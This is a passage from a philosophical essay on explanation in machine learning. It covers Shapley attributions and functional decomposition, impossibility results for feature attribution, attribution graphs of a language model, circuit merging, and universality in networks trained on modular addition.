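Kitcher's own theory, that explaining means deriving many facts from few patterns of argument, seems to count against pluralism. A pattern is an argument with blanks and rules for filling them in. The bank's decisions might fit this pattern: "An applicant with income _ and debt _ scores _. The bank rejects scores under 30. So the bank rejects this applicant." This pattern covers every rejection, but a more general one begins with the loans. If the bank chose the weights that minimize the squared error, a standard formula gives the weights for any set of loans, and the score follows from the weights and the applicant's income and debt.

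That one pattern answers all three questions. Changing the debt on the form gives the applicant's answer, swapping in the loans from before the recession gives the engineer's, and drawing new samples gives the theorist's. A unificationist would say that someone who knows the pattern understands the rejection better than someone who has learned three separate answers. This seems right, and it shows that different purposes don't always require different explanations.

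But the example was easy because a formula for the weights exists. Nobody has one for ordinary deep networks, and the closest thing, the kernel limit, leaves out how features form. Nor has anyone merged the two explanations of the sparrows. So how few patterns will do is partly an empirical question. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks themselves often learn a collection of locally reliable fragments rather than a few reusable principles. If so, there may be no short set of patterns that explains what a particular network does, even if there is one that explains how networks learn.

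Counting patterns is also not enough, because "The computer followed its program, and this is what the program produced" fits every output of every model and explains almost nothing. Kitcher therefore required patterns to be stringent, meaning that their blanks can be filled only in certain ways. However, there is no agreed way to weigh stringency against coverage.

Kitcher did not think that unification requires reducing everything to physics. In a 1984 paper, which Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira quote, he called the existence of multiple explanations "the reflection of levels of organization in nature". He was a kind of pluralist, but his pluralism relied on the levels that Potochnik rejects.

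### When two explanations compete

If explanations serve different purposes, anyone whose explanation is criticized can reply that it answers a different question. A pluralist therefore has to say when two explanations compete. Robertson and Wilson answer that explanations at the same level tend to exclude each other, while those at different levels need not. But this helps only if one can tell whether two explanations are at the same level without first knowing whether they compete. It also gives no reason to expect the conflict between the engineer's and the theorist's answers, which differ greatly in generality.

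A better test is to compare what the explanations predict, regardless of their levels. If they predict different results from the same change to the same system, they cannot both be right. The explanation based on the clerk's errors conflicts with the theorist's account of sampling in this way, because they predict different scores for a model fitted to a fresh sample.

Explanations can also compete without contradicting each other. Suppose that on a given day lightning and a discarded match each have a 1% chance of occurring, independently, and that either would start a bushfire and nothing else could. Once there is a fire, the probability of each is about 50%. If we then learn that lightning struck, the probability of a match falls back to 1%. Learning about the lightning does not make climate change less likely in this way. Two explanations can therefore both be accepted if their predictions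 agree and evidence for one does not weaken the case for the other.

When explanations do conflict, the more detailed one has no automatic advantage. Potochnik and McGill note that biologists often trust physiological models over models of whole regions, although the physiological models usually leave out competition between species. Experiments have to settle the conflict, which requires explanations definite enough to test. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, asks researchers to state a "signature" for each idea, a pattern that should appear in real models if the idea is right. For example, if a fixed kernel explains early training, a network's predictions should at first closely match those of the kernel theory, then drift away as the network's features change. The early match should be closer in wider networks. Experiments on image classifiers have found the early agreement. The kernel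 explanation and one based on changing features therefore compete over any given stage of training, but each can be right about a different stage.

The test cannot settle disputes in which both sides expect the same results. Putnam and Sober could agree about how any change to the peg or the board would affect the result, and still disagree about whether the geometry explains it better than the particles do. Potochnik would ask what the explanation is for, and Kitcher would ask which pattern covers more cases.

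## Do explanations of single predictions add up to an explanation of the model?

Räz concludes that a full account of the function a network computes would make separate explanations of single predictions unnecessary, because it entails the network's answer to every input. But many functions are too complex for anyone to grasp, so people use approximations or look at a few particular cases instead. It is also hard to say which functions are simple enough to grasp, because simplicity has no general formal definition.

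A common approximation is a surrogate, a simpler model that engineers train to imitate the original. Páez considers using a surrogate decision tree as a template that gives a reason for the bank's decision once one applicant's details are filled in. But Rudin's objection to simplified explanations applies here too. A surrogate is bound to be wrong in places, so it may give the wrong reason for a particular prediction.

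That leaves explanations of single predictions. Whether enough of them would explain the model depends on what each one contains.

### Dividing up a prediction

Many local methods give each input feature a score, or attribution, for its contribution to the prediction. SHAP, one of the best known, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. We start from the average prediction, reveal the features one at a time, and note how much each changes the expected output. The order can matter, so a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

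Suppose a model predicts how many bikes a city will rent out from how warm and how dry the day is. Let x be warmth and y dryness, both measured in steps above average, and suppose they vary independently. The (invented) model is

f(x, y) = 2x + xy

in hundreds of bikes above the average day. On a warm, dry day with x = 1 and y = 1, it predicts 3. If we know only that x = 1, the expected output is 2, because y averages 0. If we know only that y = 1, the expected output is 0, because x averages 0.

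| Order | Change from revealing warmth | Change from revealing dryness |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth first | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Dryness first | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Another model, g(x, y) = 2.5x + 0.5y, has the same attributions on the same day, 2.5 and 0.5. But on a warm, humid day, at (1, −1), f predicts 1 and g predicts 2. Anyone who knows f can work out the attributions at (1, 1), but those attributions alone aren't enough to tell whether the model is f or g.

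### From the whole function to one prediction

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, make the downward step exact. They split a function into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction for each combination of features:

f(x, y) = m₀ + m₁(x) + m₂(y) + m₁₂(x, y)

There are many ways to split a function into parts, for example by moving a constant from one part to another, so Hiabu and colleagues add a condition on the averages of the parts that leaves only one way. For the bike model, the main effect of warmth is 2x, the interaction is xy, and the other parts are zero. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that includes it. The Shapley value is therefore 2x + xy/2 for warmth and xy/2 for dryness, which at (1, 1) are the 2.5 and 0.5 in the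 table.

Each part of the decomposition depends only on its own features. Warmth therefore has the same main effect, 2, on two equally warm days, even though its Shapley value is 2.5 on the dry day and 1.5 on the humid one. The Shapley value combines the main effect with a share of the interaction, and this can mislead. On a warm and extremely humid day, at (1, −3), warmth gets a positive value, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, even though one more step of warmth would lower the prediction from −1 to −2.

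In real bike rental data, Hiabu and colleagues found that the working-day feature had no main effect. It mattered only in combination with other features, such as the hour. On working days people rented more bikes in the morning and fewer around noon and at night.

This method gives a complete global explanation, but the number of parts doubles with each added feature. Five features produce 32 parts, counting the constant, and twenty produce more than a million. The exact calculation is feasible only for models that combine a few features at a time, such as sums of shallow decision trees. The method is little help with InceptionV1, whose labels depend on thousands of pixels together.

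Even a single Shapley value can depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. This version of SHAP works out what happens when a feature is unknown by combining feature values that may never occur together in the data. Two models that agree on every realistic input can therefore get different attributions. Hiabu and colleagues cite earlier work that exploited this to hide a model's reliance on a protected feature.

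### Adding up two explanations

Suppose we don't know the bike model but do know that it has the form ax + by + cxy. The attributions of warmth at (1, 1) and (1, −1) then give two equations:

- a + c/2 = 2.5
- a − c/2 = 1.5

So a is 2 and c is 1. The attribution of dryness at (1, 1) is b + c/2 = 0.5, so b is 0. We have recovered the whole model from two local explanations, and can predict that its output at (2, 3) will be 10.

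The two predictions, 3 and 1, would not have been enough without the attributions. They imply that a = 2 and b + c = 1, which is consistent with outputs of both 7 and 10 at (2, 3). The explanations therefore add information here.

But the assumption about the form is already a claim about the whole model, and the calculation fails without it. If the model could combine x and y in any other way, a finite number of attributions would not determine its predictions for the remaining days. Attributions for every possible day would determine the model, but only because each day's attributions add up to the difference between that day's prediction and the average prediction, so a list of the predictions would work just as well.

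### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Deep networks come in far more shapes than ax + by + cxy. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that an attribution may then be useless for inferring what a model does even near the input it explains. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline prediction. Linear means that if a model simply adds separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own.
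- **The baseline reaches outside the neighborhood in question.** The baseline could be the training data or a single blank input, such as a black image.
- **The class of models is rich enough.** Whatever a model does near the input, the class must contain models that do the same there and follow many different straight-line shapes elsewhere. Ordinary networks of moderate size meet this condition.

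SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first condition. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along the path from the baseline to the input.

Two models with warmth, x, as their only feature illustrate why the theorem holds. The baseline is an average day, where x = 0. Model A predicts 3x. Model B's prediction rises by 5 per unit of x until x = 0.8, then falls by 5 per unit. Both predict 0 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, so warmth's attribution at x = 1 is 3 in both models. If the day were slightly warmer, A's prediction would go up and B's would go down.

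A rule that guesses the direction from the attribution has to treat A and B alike. If it answers "up" with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for any two behaviors one might want to tell apart. They write the result as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the chances of a correct answer for the least favorable model of each kind. Tossing a coin does equally well.

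The result covers two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding out whether raising or lowering a feature would improve a decision. The other is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that affects a diagnosis. Researchers studying cancer trials had concluded from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules made no difference to survival. The bike model shows how that inference can fail. At (1, −4), warmth gets an attribution of exactly 0, yet one more step of warmth would lower the prediction by 2.

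Simpler methods, such as the gradient, can do better. The gradient is the slope of the model's output at a given input, and it is reliable for small enough changes to that input. At (1, −3) the bike model's slope for warmth is −1, which correctly implies that the model would predict fewer riders on a slightly warmer day. All the usual methods also work if the model is linear.

A worst case over all possible models may not apply to the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time, and compared the effects with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result matters less because the test treated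 each pixel as a feature, while people looking at a saliency map of a corgi care about parts such as the ears, which cover many pixels.

The recommended alternative is to change the input many times and watch the output. Suppose we want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By the paper's formula, five evaluations would detect such an effect 92% of the time for one feature. Reaching 90% would take roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten features together, and about 10⁴⁰ for a hundred. Checking local behavior this way therefore soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows, unless we know something about the model's structure.

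### Tracing one prompt

Attributions to the input omit the steps between the input and the model's answer. Knowing these steps for one answer might let researchers tell how the model would handle other questions. Attribution graphs are an attempt to show these steps in language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a graph in several stages. A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers, which process the information at each word. The neurons in these other layers often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for these layers, made of features that are easier to interpret and only a few of which are active at a time. For one prompt, they then fix the attention at its values in the original model and add error terms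 to correct the substitute's mistakes, so that the output for that prompt exactly matches the original.

The graph's edges show how much each active feature contributes to the next:

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the activity of feature s and w is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so within a single prompt the explanation is a sum of its parts. The researchers remove the least important nodes and group the rest by hand.

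Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. Their cases range from planning a rhyme to giving a false answer. In the simplest, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also shows a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

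The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This replacement resembles the swaps used to test causal abstractions, and the results are good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt.

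Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from the successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does. Even with a graph for every prediction, most predictions would therefore lack a good explanation.

### Why the graphs are hard to join

The corrections that make a graph exact apply to one prompt only. Without them, the best substitute for a smaller model predicted the same next word as the original on just 50% of test prompts, which excluded those on which the original was wrong or very confident. The fixed attention is also specific to the prompt, and the graph does not explain it. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, a graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not how the model used the second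 "Aunt" to find the earlier "Sally".

Another problem is deciding when two graphs contain the same step. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but they found no feature that was active on all of them, so a step that recurs in twelve graphs could look like several different steps. People can group the features by hand, but then the combined explanation depends on how they group them.

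The substitute's weights are the same for every prompt, so one can read the connections between features directly from them, without the graphs. Many strong connections have no effect, however, because they link features that are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed much of this noise, but it also tends to hide inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active at the same time.

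The approach worked best for adding two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the sum, while another computes the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues took the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 such sums and could interpret most of the connections between them, so the pattern found in one sum became part of an explanation of how the model adds such numbers in general.

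Even this account predicts imperfectly. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have made it answer 92, with the last digit from 6 + 6, but it answered 91.

### Attempts to combine them

Some work from 2026 reduces the labor. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of completions of Wikipedia text and had a model pick out the interesting ones. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that traces a whole dataset of questions about capitals and sorts the features into 64 groups. These methods could make far more graphs readable, but each graph would still be a separate explanation.

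*Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes a way to merge graphs for different phrasings of one fact. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest. Both have an ordinary average of 1. *Circuit-Diff* uses two other averages. One gives the features 1 and 0.25, which favors the feature that recurs, and the other gives them 1 and 2, which favors the feature with one strong effect. The first is suited to explaining what the phrasings share, and the second to including everything that matters to any of them.

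Merging can also produce an explanation that looks more unified than the model is. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with puzzles about which object is in which box, then searched for one circuit that handled both. On their scale, 0 means no better than having no circuit and 1 means as good as the full model, though scores can fall outside this range. The merged circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two skills use different mechanisms. Nearly all of the merged circuit's connections came from the circuits found for each task separately. The merged circuit reproduced the answers because it contained both mechanisms, but a reader could not tell this from its high scores.

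They then tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another version. Both circuits worked on the other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs of versions. Just one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In one model, a circuit found from questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Other results are more encouraging. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), prompts that give instructions and prompts that give examples for the same task share, on average, 73% of one kind of attention component. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) suggest how both findings could be right. They traced sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango in several languages. The models reused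 the same components across languages, but the signals passing between the components often differed. It may therefore be easier to combine local explanations into a list of the parts a model uses than into an account of what those parts do.

### Predicting new cases

The most direct test would be to use a set of local explanations to predict a model's behavior on new inputs. The explanations add something only if these predictions beat those of someone who has seen only the model's earlier answers, as they did for the bike model. The experiments by Rai and colleagues come close to this test, since they run circuits on inputs other than those the circuits were derived from. But running a circuit on a new input is easier than predicting the model's behavior from an explanation.

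Finding a group of features for the state in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals does not show that the answers depend on it, because the model may also use a shortcut. For a stricter test, researchers could study the graphs for 50 cities and then predict, for 50 others, which answers will change when they replace the features for the state. They would also need a control like the one in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing another task's. If both removals do equal damage, the circuit is not specific to the task.

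If the graphs correctly predicted the model's answers about new cities, that would show that they add up to an explanation of how the model names state capitals. To explain the whole model, the same graphs would also have to predict its answers to other kinds of questions.

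## Does a mechanism found in one network explain the whole class?

Suppose researchers established how one language model names state capitals. Another model with the same architecture, trained on the same text from different random weights, might do it differently. According to the universality hypothesis, the two models will usually use similar mechanisms, because networks trained on similar tasks tend to learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues found early evidence for this in the curve detectors of several image networks. If the hypothesis is true, analyzing one network explains much about its whole class.

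Researchers have studied this question most closely using addition modulo n, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by n. On a clock, n = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The task is small enough to check every input, since n = 59 gives only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add.

### Adding on a clock face

A network can solve the task much as a clock does, by giving each number an angle. With n = 12, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network stores the coordinates of these points, not the angles, but two identities from trigonometry are enough to add the angles:

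cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point. The right answer, 2, gets a score of 1, but the answers 1 and 3 are only 30 degrees away and score 0.87, so a small error could make the network choose one of them. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, helps separate them. Counting from 0 to 12 goes around this circle five times, so it has frequency 5, while the ordinary clock face has frequency 1. On the second circle, the neighbors of 2 are 7 and 9, and 1 and 3 are almost opposite it.

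| Answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

The answers missing from the table each total 0 or less, so the answers with the next-highest totals are now 0 and 4, and the right answer's lead has grown from 0.13 to 1. Each coordinate on such a circle forms a wave when plotted against the numbers, so researchers call these Fourier features, after the mathematics of breaking signals into waves.

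### One algorithm, then two, then three

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in small transformers. According to the history in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the weights and activity contained waves of three to eight frequencies, and experiments that removed parts of the networks supported the interpretation. Nanda and two coauthors then proposed a more general version for all groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo, such as turning a clock hand or shuffling cards.

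The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that changing the training settings could produce a different algorithm. They named Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of the points for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), at 210 degrees, halfway between 270 and 150. Later steps have to double that angle, which gives 420 degrees, or 60 again.

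The clock's result is always on the rim of the circle, but the pizza's result is closer to the center the farther apart the two numbers are on the circle. For 9 and 5, it is halfway between the center and the rim. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, it is the center itself, so this circle gives no information about their sum. Zhong and colleagues found both algorithms in one network.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained to combine permutations, the reorderings of a list, under the same conditions as the work on general groups. They found circuits based on cosets instead of the general algorithm. Cosets are equal-sized blocks that the group's operations move around whole. On the clock face, {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11} are cosets, because adding the same number to every member of one block always gives one of these three blocks.

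It was also unclear why the transformers used a handful of frequencies while the simplest networks used every available frequency, about n/2 in total. McCracken and colleagues write that by this point the universality hypothesis "appeared untenable".

### Narrowing down the answer

They nevertheless argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one replace a sum modulo 12 with two easier sums, modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. On a clock, the hours 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and the hours 2, 6 and 10 leave remainder 2 when divided by 4. Only 2 is in both lists, so 9 + 5 equals 2 modulo 12.

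This works only if n splits into factors with no common divisor, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace the exact cosets with approximate ones, which are stretches of neighboring numbers on one of the circles. On the 12-hour clock, the stretch containing the answer might be {1, 2, 3} on the frequency-1 circle and {9, 2, 7} on the frequency-5 circle, and again only 2 is in both. Exact cosets are a special case. At frequency 4, for example, each hour is 120 degrees, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 land on the same point.

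To test this, they trained networks of one to four layers with many settings and random seeds. Some were multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers). Others were the two kinds of transformer that Zhong and colleagues had studied, one with fixed, uniform attention (the pizza kind) and one with learned attention (the clock kind). In every architecture, most first-layer neurons closely fitted the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. In perceptrons, the researchers could replace the neurons in every layer with the fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy. Later layers of the transformers also needed terms that depend on a + b, as the clock's do.

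Networks trained with n = 66 preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, as one would expect if they do something like the remainder theorem. But the researchers had originally expected networks to use such frequencies wherever they existed. Often they found only one such frequency, alongside others that gave no exact cosets, and saw no meaningful difference between the neurons for the two kinds of frequency. They introduced approximate cosets to cover both. The idea is therefore partly a revision made after seeing the data, so the most important evidence for it comes from its later predictions.

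### How many circles are enough

One such prediction concerns the number of frequencies, m. McCracken and colleagues assume that each frequency adds a cosine score, as in the table above, and that the frequencies are random. They prove that with probability at least ρ, the right answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65 for n = 59, so five frequencies are enough for the right answer, which scores 5, to lead by more than 0.5. Increasing n tenfold to 590 raises the right-hand side to only 6.53, so seven frequencies are enough.

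Roughly, a wrong answer can score nearly as high as the right one only if it happens to be close to it on nearly every circle. Each added circle makes that less likely by about the same factor, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n, so the number of circles needed grows like the logarithm of n. A network exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so when the right answer's lead grows with m, the wrong answers also become exponentially less probable.

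In clock-type transformers, pizza-type transformers and perceptrons, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, for both prime and composite n. This is good evidence, because the theorem could have been true only of networks that training never produces.

The bound still only describes how many frequencies are sufficient. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (a learned list of coordinates for each number) use all 29 frequencies when n = 59, which is consistent with the bound. Adding a layer or an embedding cuts the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. Networks can also solve the task with a single frequency, but such solutions are rare and have poor margins. The assumption of random frequencies fits n = 66 less well, because networks use some frequencies more often than others in that case.

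### A disc and a doughnut

The same group returned to the clock and the pizza in December 2025 with *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They take all the first-layer neurons with one frequency and treat their joint activity for each pair (a, b) as a point in space. The points for all the pairs form a shape. If the two waves in each neuron are in step, the shape is a flat disc, which is the pizza. If the waves are unrelated, it is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. They prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, these are the only possible shapes. The clock has neither shape, because it puts every sum on the rim of one circle.

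The researchers trained hundreds of networks with n = 59 to test whether the conditions hold. Both kinds of transformer produced discs, and the distributions of their waves were almost the same, scoring about 0.02 on a measure where 0 means identical. Perceptrons that add the two embeddings together scored 0.10 and 0.12 against the transformers. The researchers also examined a group of neurons in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group, and the shape was a disc. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

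The real exception, a perceptron that receives the two embeddings side by side, learned the torus. But adding the torus's two circles together gives the disc, so the disc is a flattened torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one common shape or a flattened version of it.

### Discovery or coarse description

A coarse enough description will fit all networks that give the same answers. For example, "it adds modulo 59" is true of every network that does this task accurately, but it only restates the function. A shared description is informative if it rules out some of the ways a network could have got the right answers.

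The finding that neurons rise and fall at a few frequencies is informative because a network could add two numbers modulo 59 without such neurons. It could have stored all 3,481 answers in a table, or added the numbers and subtracted 59 whenever the total was 59 or more.

Approximate cosets add less evidence for the abstract algorithm. The definition allows a stretch of any length, up to the whole circle, and any wave is positive on some stretch of its own circle. Knowing that the neurons are waves is therefore almost enough to conclude that they respond to approximate cosets. So most of the evidence for the abstract algorithm is evidence for the waves, the small number of frequencies and the preference for exact cosets at n = 66.

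The more abstract description is useful when the waves change shape. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) contains a proof that idealized networks built from square waves, which are on for half the circle and off for the other half, also reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer widens. The description in terms of narrowing down the answer applies to these networks at least as well as before, although it isn't obvious that the one about adding angles does.

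Periodic features also appear well outside the networks in the original dispute. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that image generators trained on pictures of modular sums learn these features and combine them using the same trigonometric identities.

The shared description leaves out how many neurons take part in the computation, and the best evidence for this comes from varying how networks learn. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained perceptrons on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules, which are the procedures that turn errors into changes to the weights. Every rule that led to success on new sums produced the same wave-based computation, but the number of neurons involved differed greatly. A network trained with a standard rule used the equivalent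 of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When the researchers rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron received a signal of the same size, the network used about 254, and its accuracy on new sums was about two percentage points lower than with the standard rule.

The spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly inactive. Both kinds add with waves, so this is a case of multiple realization in which the neurons can be counted. The shared mechanism explains why both kinds get new sums right, but not which kind would better withstand damage or adapt faster to a new task.

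Sager and colleagues also report that their networks did not use the pizza algorithm, which seems to conflict with the finding that most networks learn the disc. The results may be compatible, because Sager's networks receive the two numbers side by side, like the perceptrons that learned the torus.

The similarity between these networks is a discovery about how they get the right answers, but for anyone who wants to explain something else about them, it is partly an effect of coarse description. For example, the pizza account predicts that activity in a frequency group will be weaker when the inputs a and b are far apart on that group's circle, and the clock account does not. A closer look settled this disagreement for the transformers, but describing both mechanisms as approximate remainder theorems would not have been enough to settle it.

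### Why training finds the waves

Showing that waves can solve the task, even in every network examined so far, does not explain why training finds them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the existence of the compact Fourier solution doesn't prove that gradient descent must find it quickly. Training rewards a network only for getting the training sums right, which it could do by memorizing them.

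Networks often memorize their training examples at first. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that got every training example right while failing on new ones, and then, after much more training, quite suddenly began to succeed on new ones. They called this grokking, and it doesn't always happen. All the networks that Sager and colleagues trained fitted their training sums, but with some learning rules they never generalized.

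Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to be important. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that if the steps and the decay are both tiny, a network that has memorized its examples stays close to the set of perfect fits and moves through it in whichever direction shrinks the weights fastest. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, it quickly reaches about 0 and 2, which fit the example but give 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to 1 and 1, where the sum of their squares is 2 instead of 4 and the model correctly predicts 8 for 3 + 5.

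This explains the delay well, but the smallest weights gave the right rule only because the task was addition. If the rule had been "ignore the first number and double the second", the same example would have fitted it, and weight decay would have moved the model away from the correct rule. The circles appeared in a simulation with n = 37, not in Musat's theorem. In that simulation, the first layer followed an approximate equation derived from the theory, and accuracy on new sums was no better than guessing for about 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000. The work also assumes squared error, while classifiers usually train on cross-entropy.

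He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how a neuron comes to have a single frequency. Random initial weights are a mixture of waves of every frequency. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the wave's strength in the incoming weights, β its strength in the outgoing weights, and D the misalignment between the two. While the weights are small,

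dα/dt ≈ 2nαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ nα² cos D

Each frequency grows without affecting the others, and training also reduces D. Once the waves are aligned and their strengths are in balance, each strength grows in proportion to its own square. If two frequencies start at strengths of 0.02 and 0.01, in units where the growth rate equals the square, they reach 0.1 and 0.017 after 40 units of time, and 1 and 0.02 after 49. The stronger frequency has gone from twice the strength of the other to about fifty times. He and colleagues call this a lottery, because the random initial weights decide which frequency wins in each neuron. In their main experiment, with n = 23, the 512 neurons ended up covering all 11 possible frequencies.

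They also show how the neurons produce an answer together. Each neuron contributes a signal that peaks at the right answer, plus noise that depends on the neuron's phase, or where its wave starts. When the phases are evenly spread, most of the noise cancels. The rest forms two false peaks, each half as high as the true one, at twice each of the numbers being added. For 9 + 5 modulo 23, the true peak is at 14 and the false ones are at 18 and 10.

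The proofs mostly assume that neurons square their input, that the initial weights are very small and that the training data include every sum. An experiment makes the first assumption more plausible. When the researchers replaced the ReLU function in a trained network with x² or |x|, the network still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level expected from guessing.

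With a quarter of the sums held out of training, they observed grokking in three stages. The network first memorized the training sums, and the only held-out sums it got right were reversed versions of these, such as 5 + 9 after training on 9 + 5. Then the dominant frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the error on new sums fell sharply. Finally, weight decay slowly cleaned up what was left.

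This analysis starts by writing the weights as waves, so it doesn't explain why waves are the right units. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to derive the waves from the training data. They point out that training need not discover Fourier features just because these features "can represent modular addition".

Their derivation uses a symmetry of the task. If the first number is 1, the answer is one step on from the second number, and if it is 2, the answer is two steps on. Each first number therefore corresponds to a shift around the circle. Most patterns change under a shift, as when a spike at 5 becomes a spike at 6, but a shifted wave is the same wave with a different phase. Waves are the patterns that all the shifts preserve in this way. Wang and colleagues prove that when the weights are small, the most important terms in the gradient depend on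 the data through these shifts. Each frequency then evolves almost independently, as He and colleagues had found by assuming waves from the start.

Weight decay acts as a threshold here: a neuron remains active only if one of its frequencies grows faster than the decay shrinks it. In an experiment where a tenth of the training answers were random, networks without weight decay learned every training answer but got none of the new sums right. With a little decay, they learned nearly everything, including the random answers. With five times as much, they still generalized but forgot the random answers, and with ten times as much, they failed to converge on a solution.

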